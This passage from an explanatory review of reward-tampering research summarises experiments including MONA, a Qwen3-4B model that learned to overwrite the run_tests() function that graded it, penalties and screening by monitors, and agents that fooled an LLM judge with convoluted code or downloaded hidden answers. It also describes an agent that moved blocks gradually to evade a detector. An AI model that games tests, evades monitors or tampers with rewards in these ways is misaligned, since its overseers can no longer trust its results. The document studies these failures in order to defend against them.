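Most of the improvement came from approval itself. Approval rates an action's long-term usefulness, so the agent can ignore future rewards. An agent trained this way has no reason to seek out the blocks, though it may tamper with any it passes. Decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. A network trained on the true rewards provided the approval, so the experiment assumed an accurate supervisor. Decoupled approval still fails if tampering overwrites all feedback with a constant.

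The detector worked well on an agent trained without it, but an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, also relies on approval. It trains each step only on that step's reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, and this estimate must not depend on what happens next. In one grid environment, an agent could block a camera and then earn the reward for one delivery twice. Ordinary training taught the agent to do this, but MONA didn't.

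MONA thus removes the reinforcement for an edit that pays off at a later step, unless the overseer approves of the edit. MONA doesn't help if the edit raises the reward for the same step. Agents trained with it also can't learn good plans whose value the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed the result for the camera grid. But when the approval came from a learned model instead of a perfect overseer, the agents did not yet perform the task as well.

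### Penalties and screening for language models

Researchers have also compared ways to stop a language model from overwriting the tests that evaluate it. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems and mentioned in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. If the model's answer defined a function with that name, the model's version replaced the real one. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat this way in 0.09% of its answers. After 80 to 100 steps, cheating answers outnumbered correct ones in every run, and the trained models cheated on 79% of test problems.

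The researchers then added a monitor that flagged cheating. They either subtracted a penalty from the reward of each flagged answer or left flagged answers out of the update, which they called screening. Each combination had three runs:

| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| The real tests | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| A probe that reads the model's internal activity | 0% cheating | One run learned to cheat |
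| A language-model judge | Some protection | Two runs learned to cheat |

The first row shows the best a monitor could do, since developers who can run the real tests out of the model's reach could use them as the reward. Screening was less effective against cheating than penalties because it never discourages related habits, so the model could still learn to overwrite the function in answers that were correct anyway. But inaccurate monitors also penalised honest answers, which made the model a worse programmer.

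A penalty can also be too small for the monitor's accuracy. When the researchers flipped 10% of the first monitor's labels, one run with a penalty of 3 still learned to cheat. Before the penalty, a cheating answer earned 3.5, while an honest wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5. Because the monitor flagged only nine in ten cheats, cheating earned an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8, more than the honest wrong answer. The penalty would have had to exceed 3 / 0.9, or about 3.33, to make cheating earn less.

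Inoculation prompting, which presents the cheating as acceptable during training, gave modest protection that varied widely between runs.

*From Rebound to Remedy* used a similar setup with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. To find the internal signature of a shortcut, the researchers compared the models' activity on pairs of sentences in which only one described a shortcut. They then reduced the reward of rollouts with an above-average signature before GRPO computed the advantages.

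| Treatment | Cheating, Phi-4-mini | Cheating, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Suppressing the signature while the model writes | 72.3% | 53.4% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Reduced reward for shortcuts | 24.9% | 15.1% |

In the most successful version, the program multiplies the reward of such a rollout by $1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)$, where $z$ measures how far the signature is above the group's average. For positive $z$, $\sigma(z)$ lies between 0.5 and 1, so with $\alpha = 1$ a cheating rollout keeps up to half its reward. Phi-4-mini still cheated 84% of the time at that setting. With $\alpha = 2$, the multiplier is never positive, and the rate fell to 24.9%. An honest success with an above-average signature would lose its reward too. If every rollout in a group cheats, those with the weakest signature keep the most reward, so training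 could make cheating harder to detect. The paper notes that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler.

Jose and Stastny tried to stop misbehaviour from spreading to other situations after a model learned to cheat, rather than to stop the cheating itself. They first trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix faults. The model then defended this view in interviews and debates. Next, they trained it with GRPO on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating.

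The documents led the model to learn to cheat sooner and raised its misbehaviour scores on other tests to between 0.37 and 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without reading them. By contrast, inoculation prompts during training kept the scores of models that had not read the documents close to those of models that never cheated.

In a second experiment, documents linking reward hacking to a particular style of moral reasoning did lead cheating models to adopt that style. Jose and Stastny therefore suspect that documents can create a new association more easily than break an existing one, such as the link between cheating and other misconduct. They used only one model and one training environment, and a larger or more specific set of documents might work better.

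### Faults that protection leaves in place

A reward function can be fully protected from tampering and still reward the wrong thing. *Gaia2* (2026) reports training experiments in which an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code. The code overwhelmed the language model judging the answers, which then passed wrong ones. The agent had not changed the verifier, so checking the verifier for tampering would have found nothing. The researchers solved the problem by adding a check on the style of the answers.

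A verifier that correctly compares an agent's output with the right answers can still reward the wrong behaviour. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which agents had to work out which records in a telecoms dataset belonged together. One agent built a program to do this from the data. Another found the hidden answers online, downloaded them and converted them to the required format. Both received the full reward, because the verifier checked only the final file.

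MCVL has the same limit. Opryshko and colleagues note that if the reward model has already learned to reward hitting the targets in CoastRunners, the screening would let the agent learn to circle them. The parcel robot's protected program would likewise keep returning 1 for a brick until its designers changed the delivery test, for example by having it scan the parcel's label.
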